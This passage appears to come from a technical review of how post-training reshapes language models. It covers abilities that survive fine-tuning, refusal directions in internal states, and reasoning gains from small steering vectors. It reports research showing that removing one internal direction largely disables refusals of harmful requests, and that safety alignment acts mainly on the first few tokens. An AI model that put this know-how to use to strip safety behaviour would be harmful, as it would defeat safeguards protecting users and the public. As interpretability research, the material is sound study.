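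### Telling recovery from fast relearning

A model that regains an ability after retraining could have quickly learned it from scratch. The most direct control is a comparison model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues used one in a more realistic experiment, with 12-layer models that write children's stories. They pretrained a model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, and then retrained it on stories with twists. The comparison model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of generated stories that had a twist, as judged by another language model.

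| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Same, but some prompts asked for a twist that the story lacked | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw a twist in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The last two models make the best comparison because they start from the same level. After 30 steps, the model that had previously learned about twists wrote them nearly twice as often as the other. After 3,000 steps the advantage was gone, so an experimenter who measured only at the end would have missed it. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from a small number of stories.

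A stricter control for factual knowledge is to test the model on facts that the retraining data leave out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" When they trained it further on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

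They then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost these facts should have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100 percent when retrained after the first 150 steps on new people, and 96 percent when retrained at the end of that training. The model had kept the facts but had stopped giving them in answer to questions.

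This control works less well for skills, because practice on some sums can teach a model to do others. Sheikh took a different approach in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each. The model still solved about 95 percent of the test problems, but 20 further updates on everyday instructions, at a high learning rate, lowered its accuracy to 59.3 percent. A version trained once on each of 4,480 solutions stayed at 94.7 percent after the same updates.

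Five updates on fresh solutions then closed 98 percent of the gap between the two versions. The same updates barely changed the undamaged version, but this is only weak evidence that they did not teach mathematics, since that version had little room to improve. Sheikh found stronger evidence by retraining the damaged model on responses that showed the format of written reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty of these updates closed the gap just as well. The damaged model must have kept its mathematical ability and lost the habit of reasoning through to an answer.

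Sheikh's results also show that prompts can fail to bring out an ability the model still has. Adding the word "Wait" when the damaged model stopped too early recovered 41 percent of the loss. After a harsher round of training, on puzzles whose answers included no reasoning, adding "Wait" recovered only 6.5 percent. A few updates of reasoning training still restored that model too.

If an ability returns without retraining, relearning cannot explain its return. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, several labels in the prompt meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards the model could no longer count "a" under that label, but it still counted "a" perfectly under the others, provided it had counted "b" often enough in pretraining.

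### How long a hidden ability lasts

More recent work confirms the reversal argument, but only for fine-tuning that does not go on too long. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, like synonyms. The language has four levels, from pairs of neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only half the alternatives at each level.

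The model soon stopped producing the other half. But when these alternatives appeared in its input, it still used them correctly to predict what came next, and it represented them in almost the same way as their synonyms. This began to break down only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how training moves a model's weights. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is then

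$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Training a model to avoid certain outputs moves its weights steadily in one direction, while the old representations fade through random drift. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour should therefore take ten times as many steps to disappear, and the representations a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate thus leaves a long period in which the behaviour is gone but the representations remain.

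Within this period, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it relearned only the top level faster, and the other three took longer than they would have from scratch. Retraining began to take longer while probes could still read the old information almost perfectly. Fine-tuning was making the unwanted outputs less and less probable, so retraining had more to undo. Slow recovery is therefore not good evidence that an ability is gone.

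Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its ability to represent French sentences declined only after step 100. It recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced French text before that decline, but relearned it much more slowly afterward. In two code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the two losses occurred on separate timescales only in some cases.

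The fine-tuning in these experiments mostly narrows what a model does, while the post-training of an assistant also teaches it new things. The experiments are good evidence that old abilities can survive fine-tuning, but they don't show what else post-training adds.

### Why an easily reversed change may be large, early or complex

A simple model of a post-trained network shows why the speed of recovery says so little about the change itself. Suppose that its logits are

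$$z(x) = z_{\text{base}}(x) + g\,n(x),$$

where $z_{\text{base}}(x)$ is what the base model would have produced for the input $x$, $n(x)$ is what post-training added, and $g$ is a single number that works as a switch. Post-training sets $g$ to 1. Retraining can bring back the base model's behaviour by moving $g$ to 0, whatever $n(x)$ is. It might be a fixed bonus for polite openings, or it might be a routine with millions of weights that adds up the prices in the pastry problem. The base model's behaviour would return equally fast.

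A change that is easy to reverse can also begin in the lowest layers, far from the output. In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which training moved the weights. The first 150 steps on new people mostly reversed the changes that had taught the model to answer questions, and the lowest layers played a large part. Changes in the internal states seemed to begin there and spread upwards. Freezing the lowest layers before training on new people left accuracy on the original people at 44 percent, compared with 11 percent without freezing. The lowest layers may matter less for other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA weights only in the first fifth of OLMo 2 13B, the model solved 22 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 30 percent when they trained the middle three fifths.

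Abilities that the base model lacked would be a more informative test. Sheikh taught Qwen3.5-9B-Base to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within the space allowed for its working. The base model solved 0.2 percent of these problems, and the best fine-tuned version 66.3 percent. The 20 updates on everyday instructions wiped out this skill in every version, although they had left ordinary mathematics intact in the model that saw each solution once.

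This result is what the deliberation reading predicts for an added ability, but it does not show whether the ability was in the late layers, and it comes from only one artificial task. A damaged model can also retain mathematical skills but fail to use them, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show that the model had lost the multiplication skill.

### An existing mechanism made stronger

Fine-tuning can also improve an ability the base model already has. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, which means remembering which thing goes with which. The model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and then must complete "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time. The base model, LLaMA 7B, was right 66 percent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic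 were right 82 percent of the time, although neither was fine-tuned on this task.

The researchers found 72 attention heads in the base model that accounted for its whole score. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages and left the MLPs alone, the model was still right 66 percent of the time. Some of the 72 heads locate the right object in the text and pass its position along. Others use that position to fetch the object.

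The same 72 heads did the same jobs in the arithmetic models, where they scored 73 and 72 percent without the other heads. The old mechanism had therefore survived, and it now outperformed the entire base model. But this improvement accounts for only about 40 percent of the gain, or 6 to 7 of the 16 percentage points. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models afresh, they found 175 heads that contributed, including most of the original 72. The new heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, so fine-tuning had kept the method while more than doubling the number of heads that carried it out.

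To see which step had improved, the researchers copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into the base model. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's score to that of the fine-tuned models. The most prominent of these heads is in layer 21 of 32, among the late layers. However, its output also reflects what the fine-tuned model's earlier layers supplied, and copying the outputs of the heads that pass the position along helped too. The improvement may therefore have begun well before layer 21.

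The fine-tuned models carried out the base model's procedure more accurately and with more of the network. Neither added computation nor reweighting describes this result well, because fine-tuning did not create a new procedure, and a fixed preference for certain words could not have produced the improvement.

### The same layers matter before and after post-training

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for continuity at a coarser scale by removing one layer at a time and measuring how many mathematics problems the model still solved. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in four versions: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

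A few layers mattered far more than the rest, and they were the same in all four versions. In Qwen the critical layer was 23, and in Llama they were 15 and 18. Removing one of these layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. On trivia questions, by contrast, removing a layer typically cost no more than 10 to 30 percent, and no layer stood out in the same way. (Removing the very first layers left the models unable to write coherent text at all.)

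The damaged models still wrote fluently and often set up problems correctly. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, the Qwen base model without layer 23 correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300.

Slips like this may explain part of the difference between mathematics and trivia. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36 percent of the time. Removing a layer could therefore make each step only slightly less reliable and still ruin most solutions, while a trivia answer needs only a few correct tokens. We would still need to look at what the layers do to explain why the damage is concentrated in the same ones in every version.

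Nepal and colleagues conclude that post-training refines a structure that pretraining created. Their results support the weaker claim that post-training did not change which layers are critical for mathematics. A layer could be critical in both the base model and the reasoning model but compute something different in each.

Llama's critical layers come just before the late part of the network, while Qwen's layer 23 is well inside the late part of its 28-layer network. Qwen's base model therefore already relied on a late layer for mathematics.

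## Refusal as a direction in a model's internal states

Refusal looks like one of the best cases for the override reading. A base model often answers harmful requests that its chat version declines, and experimenters can control much of this difference by moving the model's internal states along a single direction. Whether refusal is therefore a shallow edit depends on how much computation the model uses to set a state's position along that direction, and on which layers do that computation.

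### How a direction can represent a concept

To find a direction for a concept, researchers record the residual stream on two kinds of input and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h_\ell(x).$$

$A$ might contain true statements and $B$ false ones. Each new input has a score, $c(x) = \hat r\cdot h_\ell(x)$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1. Suppose a state had only two coordinates, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the score. A statement with the state (2.8, 5) scores 2.8, which is close to the average score of 3 for true statements.

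A difference of averages is only a correlation. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and the direction picks up those differences too. Researchers therefore test whether the direction causes the behaviour by adding it to see whether the behaviour appears and removing it to see whether the behaviour stops. If both interventions work and the model keeps its other abilities, much of the behaviour must depend on this direction, though the test does not show how the model computes the score.

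In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this test to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing a single direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, with little effect on other abilities, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

### What carries over from the base model

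If post-training only strengthened an existing refusal signal, the base model should have a similar refusal direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which compares base models with their fine-tuned and chat versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

| Property | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Layers and tokens where patching changes a true-or-false answer | Nearly the same places |
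| Truthfulness | Direction separating true from false statements | Carries over |
| Refusal | Direction separating harmful from harmless requests | Carries over poorly to chat models |
| Confidence | Last-layer neurons that scale all the logits | Largely the same neurons |

For knowledge, the maps of influential layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and chat versions of Llama. The maps set the weaker half of the range to zero, so they could miss small changes. Patching base-model states into the post-trained models almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

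The truthfulness direction carried over especially well from the base version of Llama to the chat model. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's states with an accuracy less than 4 percentage points from that of the chat model's own probe. The base model's direction was also about as effective as the chat model's own at changing the chat model's true-or-false answers.

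For refusal, by contrast, adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all 100 harmless test requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Adding the base model's direction to the version with only supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing it had no effect on refusals of harmful ones.

The low similarity between the base and chat models' refusal directions is hard to interpret because the base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests. The average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect the harmfulness of the requests, whereas the chat model's average difference also reflects refusal.

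The confidence result matters for the override reading because it concerns entropy neurons, which can change how certain a model is while hardly affecting which token ranks first. If post-training had raised confidence through these neurons, the edit would have been very shallow. But Du and colleagues identified the neurons from their weights, so the same neurons could still behave differently when their input from earlier layers changes.

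Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also found that the refusal direction is largely new. In OLMo 3 7B, the base and chat models' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and a matched random comparison rarely exceeded 0.07. The base model's direction stabilized during pretraining but did not move closer to the chat model's. The directions for moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining and still had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with their original orientation after post-training.

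Base models can already refuse harmful requests, so a new direction does not mean that refusal itself is new. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model.

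Du and colleagues also tested the reverse on the same two pairs and found that the base model's refusal direction had limited effect on the chat model. Together, these results suggest that the base models' later layers could already turn the chat model's signal into a refusal. Post-training may have mainly changed when the signal appears and how strong it is.

The base models Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included refusals written by chat models, which complicates the comparison. LLaMA 1 7B's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming that it did not understand. Removing a single direction stopped refusals in its chat version but not in the base model. In the comments on the post, a check of Pythia 12B, another early base model, found a refusal rate of only 13 percent.

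### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. At the last token of the user's request, internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token before the response, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

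To test whether the harm and refusal directions have different causal effects, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Moving the internal representation of a harmless request along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

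"No" is ambiguous in this test because it is both the correct judgement of a harmless request and a word associated with refusing. A reader raised this problem when commenting on the blog version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly encode a signal to produce refusal words. The harm direction's effect may also depend on the model. Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction reversed a third of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgements, but an apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared with a better-matched control.

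*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides evidence that the harm signal drives the refusal signal. Suppressing features associated with harm also suppressed later features associated with refusal and made refusal words less likely.

Post-training does not seem to add the ability to recognise harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compared 18 base models with their chat versions and found that probes could detect harmful requests in the base models and were not systematically more accurate in the chat versions. Like the other cases of represented but unused information, this suggests that post-training changes how a model uses information it already represents.

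### Middle-layer decisions and late-layer words

To locate that change, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* used the logit lens to track the balance between words that open a refusal, $\mathcal{R}$, and words that open a compliant response, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \ln\sum_{v\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_v(h)} - \ln\sum_{v\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_v(h)}.$$

The study measured how much each MLP changed this score, then subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones. An increase for "Sorry" that was the same on every request would largely cancel out. Summed over all the MLPs, the difference grew after post-training in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23 percent of the positive contributions in the base models and 64 percent in the chat models.

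So the late MLPs respond selectively to harmful requests, but this depends on earlier layers. Changing attention outputs in earlier layers shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much of that shift. The logit lens may also make refusal appear to arise in later layers than it does. As noted earlier, the spread across layers varied more between models when each base model and its chat version received identical text.

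Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal more directly. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages that sometimes answers harmful requests in those languages. When they strengthened its harm signal between layers 5 and 10, the model refused many more requests. The effect fell sharply after layers 11 and 12, which suggests the decision forms around there.

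The change that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layers. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. In the final layer, one component pushed strongly towards refusal, while attention pushed against it almost as strongly. The late layers therefore do more than copy the earlier harm signal.

In this model, however, refusal seems to develop over the course of the written reasoning, rather than being fully determined in the middle layers during a single pass. Strengthening the harm signal during one pass raised the score of refusal words for about two layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Strengthening it at every generated token led the model to refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The researchers confirmed some of the late-layer findings in a Qwen model but did not test this last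 result there.

Other studies also separate an early signal from its late expression, but they do not place the decision at the same layer. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that harmful requests already align with the refusal direction in the early layers of Gemma and Llama models. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that a model's persona can block the expression of refusal in the late layers, after the refusal signal has formed.

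Models may also differ in when they commit to refusing. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to commit before layer 16 of 32. After that, replacing a harmful request's internal signal with a harmless one's no longer had a consistent effect. The same replacement still affected OLMo 3 at the corresponding stage. GPT-OSS-20B could change its decision while reasoning, and on seven harmless requests, reasoning in favor of refusal led it to refuse every time. The samples are small, and the models differ in too many ways to tell why the timing varies.

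### Few tokens are not the same as few layers

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, so its effect is shallow in token position, though not necessarily in layers.

The analysis of fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues, which introduced "future alignment potential", suggests why the first tokens matter so much. Suppose that, given the text so far, a response has a probability $q$ of turning out acceptable. In their formula, the effect of a small change to the next token's logits is multiplied by

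$$q(1-q).$$

Before the response begins, $q$ might be 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.25. After the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", $q$ might be 0.99, and the factor falls to about 0.01. The same change to the logits then has about 1/25 of the effect, because the response is already likely to be a refusal.

In six Qwen reasoning models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that probes could detect harm throughout the written reasoning, but the MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal until the answer began. The first token of the answer can therefore follow a long stretch of computation that would be missed by counting the tokens whose predictions changed after post-training.

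### More than one refusal direction

Later work found that refusal has more structure than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also controls refusal. Such a set is called a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. This does not contradict the earlier finding that one direction can be enough. It means that the direction found by subtracting averages is one of many that work.

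Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including danger, missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. Most pairs of directions were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosines between 0.4 and 0.6). Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The directions mainly changed how it refused, for instance by citing safety or by saying that it did not understand.

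A possible explanation came from sparse autoencoders, which showed that the categories shared a core of features and that each also had features for its own subject or style. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control for whether the model refuses, on top of a more varied internal structure.

In their results, however, as the models refused more of the harmful requests, they also refused more of the harmless ones, until they refused nearly everything. In the terms of the authorship experiment, adding a fixed direction changes a model's bias towards refusing but does not reproduce its sensitivity to which requests are harmful. A single added vector therefore accounts for refusing, but not for how a useful chat model selects which requests to refuse.

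### What one direction implies about depth

A variation on the pastry problem shows why a single control point can depend on a longer computation. Suppose a shop's chat model must decline any order above 700 dollars. Pastries for 204, 160 and 330 dollars come to 694, so the model accepts the order. If the second pastry costs 170 instead, the total is 704 and the model declines. To follow the rule, the model must add the three prices and compare the total with the limit.

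Suppose the model sets its refusal score $c(x)$ to 1 when the total is above 700 and to 0 otherwise, and its later layers raise the probability of "Sorry" when the score is 1. Averaging over many orders would reveal a refusal direction. Removing it would stop the refusals, and adding it would make the model decline every order. A model that declined any order containing the word "croissant" could give the same results. The causal test shows that the decision passes through this direction, but not whether the model computed a sum or detected one word to reach it.

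Evidence from real models supports this distinction. Du and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's own refusal direction almost completely controlled its refusals, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the same model's refusals draw on a broad range of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson used matched pairs of requests with opposite moral verdicts and copied only the part of the internal difference that lay along moral directions. In Llama, copying this part reproduced 85 percent of the full effect on refusal, compared with 59 percent for a single harm direction.

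In OLMo 3, the corresponding part reproduced 66 percent of the effect on moral judgement but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Increasing the number of moral directions from 3 to 16 kept improving the result for judgement but not for refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrower signal of harm. This estimate comes from 42 pairs, and the interval for a related comparison between refusal and judgement included zero.

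OLMo's refusal signal also comes from many parts of the network. It took 67 attention heads to account for 80 percent of the heads' measured effect, and MLPs supplied 38 percent of the total signal. Contributions from different components add up along a direction, so removing the direction can cancel many of them at once.

A single refusal direction may also be less remarkable at the template token just before the response, where researchers usually measure it. Internal states there varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models Reblitz-Richardson studied, compared with more than 33 at ordinary tokens in the three models with reported figures. Much of the information a model has computed about a request must pass through these few dimensions to affect the first word of the response from that position.

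According to Zhou, studies that locate the effects of post-training in particular directions or layers identify where someone can read or control a behaviour, but don't establish whether the change in the late layers would still work on the state produced by the base model's earlier layers.

The better evidence that refusal is an override is that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and some can already turn the chat model's refusal signal into a refusal. Post-training may then need to do little more than connect the recognition of harm to refusal. The override would have two parts, an early harm signal and a late preference for refusal words. This would be a simple change even in a model like Llama, which uses a broad moral representation to decide whether to refuse, because pretraining had already built much of that representation.

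## Reasoning training reproduced by a few added vectors

A small edit can also reproduce most of the improvement in mathematical ability that a model gets from reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict the deliberation reading more strongly than the refusal results do, because solving a competition problem takes many steps. But those steps could take place in the text the model writes rather than in its layers.

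### Computation across layers and across tokens

A model with 28 layers computes its next token in 28 consecutive steps. Attention does not lengthen this chain, because a layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. If the model works out a sum in layer 20, layer 5 cannot use that result at the next position. But once the model writes the sum down, that token enters the first layer of the next run, and all 28 layers can build on it. Each new token can therefore add another 28 layers to the longest chain of dependent steps.

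In the pastry problem, a model might add all three prices before writing the first digit of the total, or it might write "204 + 160 = 364" and then add 330, doing only one addition at a time. The deliberation reading is about the late layers within a single run, but a model could write pages of reasoning without its late layers doing anything unusual at any one token.

### Training a vector by reinforcement learning

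In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze every weight of a model and added a trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Each vector starts at zero and is the same for every prompt and token position.

The model attempts each training problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. Training then changes the vector $s$ in the direction

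$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla_s \ln \pi_s(y\mid x)\big], \qquad a(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x),$$

where $r$ is the reward for attempt $y$ at problem $x$, and $b$ is the average reward over all attempts at that problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Then $b$ is 0.25, so correct attempts have a weight of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The vector moves in whatever direction makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

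Adding one trainable vector to each layer of Qwen means training about 100,000 numbers instead of 7.6 billion weights. Qwen averaged 42.9 percent on six mathematics tests when the researchers trained only the vectors, and 43.8 percent when they trained all the weights. Llama averaged 25.8 and 26.4 percent, respectively.

Sinii and colleagues then trained vectors in one layer at a time. The table shows average accuracy in percent, both when the model samples its tokens and when it always takes the most probable one.

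| Version | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, most probable | Llama, sampled | Llama, most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector in the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

Some of the gain in the sampled scores comes from making the model's choices less random. Without any vector, always taking the most probable token raises Qwen's score by 10.5 points, more than a third of its gain from full training, and Llama's by 9.8 points, two thirds of its gain.

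### A last-layer vector that changes the first word

No layers follow the last-layer vector, so apart from the effect of normalisation, it adds the same amount to a given token's logit on every prompt. This makes it very close to the fixed bonus in the simplest version of the override reading. In Qwen, adding this vector closed just over half of the gap between the untrained model and full training.

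The vector mainly made Qwen more likely to begin its response with "To". Although the model adds the vector at every position, raising a token's logit has little effect where that token is very improbable. For example, adding 3 to the logit would raise a token's probability from 10 to 69 percent, but from 0.01 to only 0.2 percent.

Sinii and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the vector and adding "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The model's layers were unchanged, so the better solutions came from computation that the base model could already perform but often did not start.

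A shallow late edit can therefore set off a long chain of reasoning. The edit overrides the first token, and the model deliberates in the text that follows. This also fits the experiment in which Chen and colleagues changed only Llama 2's output layer and the model began writing out its calculations.

The effect was much weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector made "Step" more likely as the first word and raised the score by 3.0 points with sampling, but by only 0.1 when the model always took the most probable token. In that case, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. One likely reason is that the vector also affects every later token and can do harm there. Llama was already a chat model, so it may also have had less to gain from a better opening.

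### Vectors in earlier layers

Passing through the last layer made the second-to-last layer's vector considerably more effective. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points within Qwen's last layer. When they added it after the whole layer, it worked about as well as the last-layer vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain, and feeding it into the value path of a single attention head recovered the rest.

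The value path carries the information that attention collects from other positions. If $A$ holds the attention weights and $U$ the states at all positions, adding $s$ to every state on this path gives

$$A\,(U + \mathbf{1}s^{\top})\,W^V = A\,U\,W^V + \mathbf{1}s^{\top}W^V,$$

because the attention weights at each position add up to one. The extra term is constant, whatever the model attends to. Ignoring normalisation, the vector therefore amounts to a fixed addition just before the MLP. In agreement with this, a vector trained at that point scored 38.8 percent, about as well as the original.

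The MLP can turn this fixed addition into different changes in different contexts. Besides making "To" more likely, the vector led Qwen to write "calculations" instead of "solution", perhaps because "solution" tends to end the working too soon. It also made new lines and Python comment markers more likely. In Llama, adding the vector after attention kept about 70 percent of its gain, but no single attention head explained the rest.

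Judged by sampled scores, the best single vectors were in layer 16 of Qwen's 28 layers and layer 9 of Llama's 32, counting from zero. Both are before the late layers. Even a vector after Qwen's first layer raised its score to 35.1 percent. Since a small edit almost anywhere can improve the model's mathematics, the edit's location is a poor guide to where the computation happens.

The vectors in different layers do not all have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues compared the average change each vector caused in Qwen's final state. The last-layer vector's change had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others, which had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The earlier vectors therefore do more than raise the probability of "To".

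### Moving the vectors between related models

If the vectors use mechanisms from pretraining, they should also work in other models with the same origin. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each layer of a model and added these vectors to related models. The table shows the average sampled scores for three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Model receiving the vectors | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Chat model's vectors | Mathematics model's vectors |
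|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Chat | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Mathematics | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |

With its own vectors, the base model matched the unmodified chat model on these tests. It also gained 18 points from the mathematics model's vectors, so the two models must share much of what those vectors rely on. But the mathematics model gained almost nothing from the chat model's vectors.

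Whether the vectors transfer can also depend on the prompt format. Vectors from the Llama base model raised the chat model's score from 3.3 to 17.0 percent when both models used the base model's format. When the chat model used a template with its own special tokens, it scored about 12 percent with or without the vectors.

### What the opening word leaves out

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model how to begin, as the experiment with "To" might suggest. They used 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025 and two models: Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained by reinforcement learning, which nearly always began with "Alright".

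In some versions, as in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment, they substituted tokens in the base model's responses wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top token where the models differ | 14.7 |
| Same opening, then the trained model's top token where the models differ | 18.4 |
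| Trained model | 19.3 |

The word "Alright" alone recovered 35 percent of the gain, but the trained model's later choices contributed more. They also lengthened the responses to an average of 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's average. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". The rest of the gain therefore depends on choosing the right token in context.

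Many of these results come from Qwen models, which seem to respond unusually strongly to format. The large effect of "To" and the weak last-layer result in Llama support this, although the comparison is between a base model and a chat model. Llama is also sensitive to format, since changing the template raised its chat version's score from 3.3 to 11.8 percent even without vectors. The substitution result is less specific to Qwen, since substitution also recovered most of Llama 3.2 3B's gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

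Qwen's mathematics models also have a reputation for improving under very weak training signals. *Reasoning with Sampling* lists random rewards among those tried. These rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so any gain from them would have to come from habits or abilities already in the model. Training a last-layer vector on random rewards would be a useful control. If that vector also came to favour "To", the effect would be weak evidence of learning from correct answers.

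### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its existing solutions more likely. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it is

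$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

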